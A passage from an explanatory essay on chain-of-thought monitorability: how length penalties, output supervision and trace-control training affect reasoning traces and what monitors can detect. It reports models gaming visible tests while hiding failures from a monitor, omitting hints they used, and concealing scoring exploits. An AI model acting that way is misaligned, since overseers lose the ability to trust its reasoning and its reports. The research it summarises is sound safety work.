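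A penalty might change the trace even if it applies only to the answer. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* found that models trained to produce safe-looking outputs can also start writing safe-looking traces. One reason is that the habit generalizes. The other is that a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking output more likely, so training reinforces both. Rewarding confident-sounding answers could plausibly remove hesitation from traces in the same two ways, though the paper didn't test this.

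### How other training changes traces

Researchers know more about training that shortens traces. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, with a length penalty on correct answers. A judge model then rated each trace from 0 to 4 for coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning needed to reach the output) and for legibility. The monitorability score is the geometric mean of the two ratings, so a trace with a 4 and a 3 scores 3.46.

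| Test | Before | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 3.794 | 3.617 | 3.480 |
| AIME | 3.869 | 3.734 | 3.628 |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 3.958 | 3.910 | 3.872 |

The losses after 200 steps range from 2% to 8%, so the traces became somewhat less complete or less clear but still scored high.

Anwar and colleagues then trained the shortened model to make its traces more informative about its outputs. For a problem x, a trace z and an output o of |o| tokens, the reward is

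r = (1/|o|) [ln P(o | x, z) − ln(average of P(o | x, z′))],

where the average covers all the traces z′ sampled for the same problem. Suppose one trace in the opening example leads to 47 and another to 53, each making its own answer 98% likely and the other answer 2% likely. If each answer is one token, the average probability of either answer is 0.5, and both traces earn ln(0.98/0.5) = 0.67. If both traces led to 47, each would earn zero, because reading one trace rather than the other would reveal nothing more about the answer.

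The training focuses on the least informative traces and limits how much the model can change the outputs it produces from a given trace. This limit discourages the model from giving its words private meanings. On GPQA Diamond, the method recovered 56.3% of the lost monitorability while keeping 80.2% of the token savings. It recovered 42.4% of the lost monitorability on MMLU-Pro and 23.6% on AIME.

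This is encouraging for developers who want short traces, but it wouldn't necessarily restore warnings of mistakes. In the example, the trace that leads to 53 earns the same reward as the one that leads to 47. The judge could give full marks to "There are 33 and 20, which makes 53" because it is also legible and contains all the reasoning behind its answer. A model could lose all its useful hesitation and still score well on this measure.

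*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* argues that, in monitoring generally, a trace must share some information with the output for a monitor to learn anything from it. This isn't sufficient, because the monitor may fail to extract the information or may judge it badly.

The same method did help a monitor detect misconduct. Anwar and colleagues applied it to a small programming model that had learned to pass the visible tests while hiding from the monitor that its programs failed other tests. Beforehand, the monitor caught 1.4% of these cases, with false alarms on 2.9% of the rest. Afterwards it caught 37.4%, with false alarms on 3.9%. The monitor caught only 3.9% of cases from a control model that was rewarded just for writing more and reached almost the same trace length, so extra words helped little unless they carried information about what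 the model was doing.

Other studies measure how well a model can control its trace. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* tested whether 13 models could follow instructions about how to write their reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. No frontier model complied more than 15.4% of the time, and the lowest rate was 0.1%. Larger models had somewhat more control. In one open model, control fell more than tenfold during reinforcement learning.

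By November, the evidence was less reassuring. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its trace, and that base models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning. OpenAI describes both abilities as imperfect proxies for monitorability but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their traces. The reinforcement learning result doesn't necessarily contradict the earlier one, because the effect may depend on the model and on what the training rewards.

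Visible hesitation may depend more on how well a model can reason without writing than on how well it can control its trace. A model that can do more of its checking internally has less need to write "wait", so its doubt could go unwritten even without a penalty. Low control offers limited protection against a penalty, because tests of control measure whether a model can change its trace on request, whereas training with a penalty changes the model itself.

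Researchers haven't settled how much a model's control over its trace affects monitoring. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (October 2026) leaves the question open. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (November 2026) found that a model trained to adopt different writing styles in its trace also became better at following other instructions about the trace, such as avoiding certain words. As the title indicates, such a model can reveal less to a monitor even though its training never rewarded evasion. This is a reason for caution about training that restricts the wording of a trace, even for harmless purposes such as saving tokens.

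Monitoring can become easier as entropy falls. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) studies reinforcement learning with checkable answers and links gains in monitorability to lower entropy in the model's responses. That result comes from ordinary training, so it doesn't show that an entropy penalty would have the same benefit.

The overall trend is towards weaker monitoring. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the institute had expected. OpenAI's system card for Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, also reports lower monitorability than in earlier models. The card defines monitorability as how much incriminating information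 about misbehaviour the trace contains, so the score might not reflect a loss of warnings about honest mistakes. Neither report attributes the trend to penalties on hesitation.

### Traces were never a full record

Overseers can lose a warning sign only if the reasoning trace showed it in the first place. In April 2025, Anthropic gave models hints about the answers to test questions and found that models that used a hint often didn't admit it in their reasoning. Reinforcement learning increased disclosure at first, but disclosure levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on another, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*. When models learned to exploit flaws in a scoring system, they disclosed it in fewer than 2% of cases.

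These results weaken the case for relying on hesitation as a safeguard against misconduct. If a model can omit the real reason for its answer, a reasoning trace without hesitation is poor evidence that nothing is wrong, whether or not training penalized uncertainty.

A reply posted with the online summary of *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* argues that the study's result should not greatly reduce hopes for trace monitoring. Using an obvious hint or a simple exploit takes so little reasoning that a model can do it without writing anything down. The model may write down much more on tasks that require long reasoning.

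*Reasoning Theater* found a similar divide between easy and hard questions. On easy recall questions, Boppana and colleagues could use probes to read the final answer from the model's activations long before a monitor could infer it from the written reasoning. Stopping the model once the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens at similar accuracy. On hard science questions it saved only up to 30%, which suggests that more of the written reasoning contributed to the answer. A penalty that removed hesitation on easy questions would therefore deprive an overseer of little useful information. On hard questions, where the model is also more likely to be wrong, the same penalty could remove some of the few written signs that an answer needs checking.
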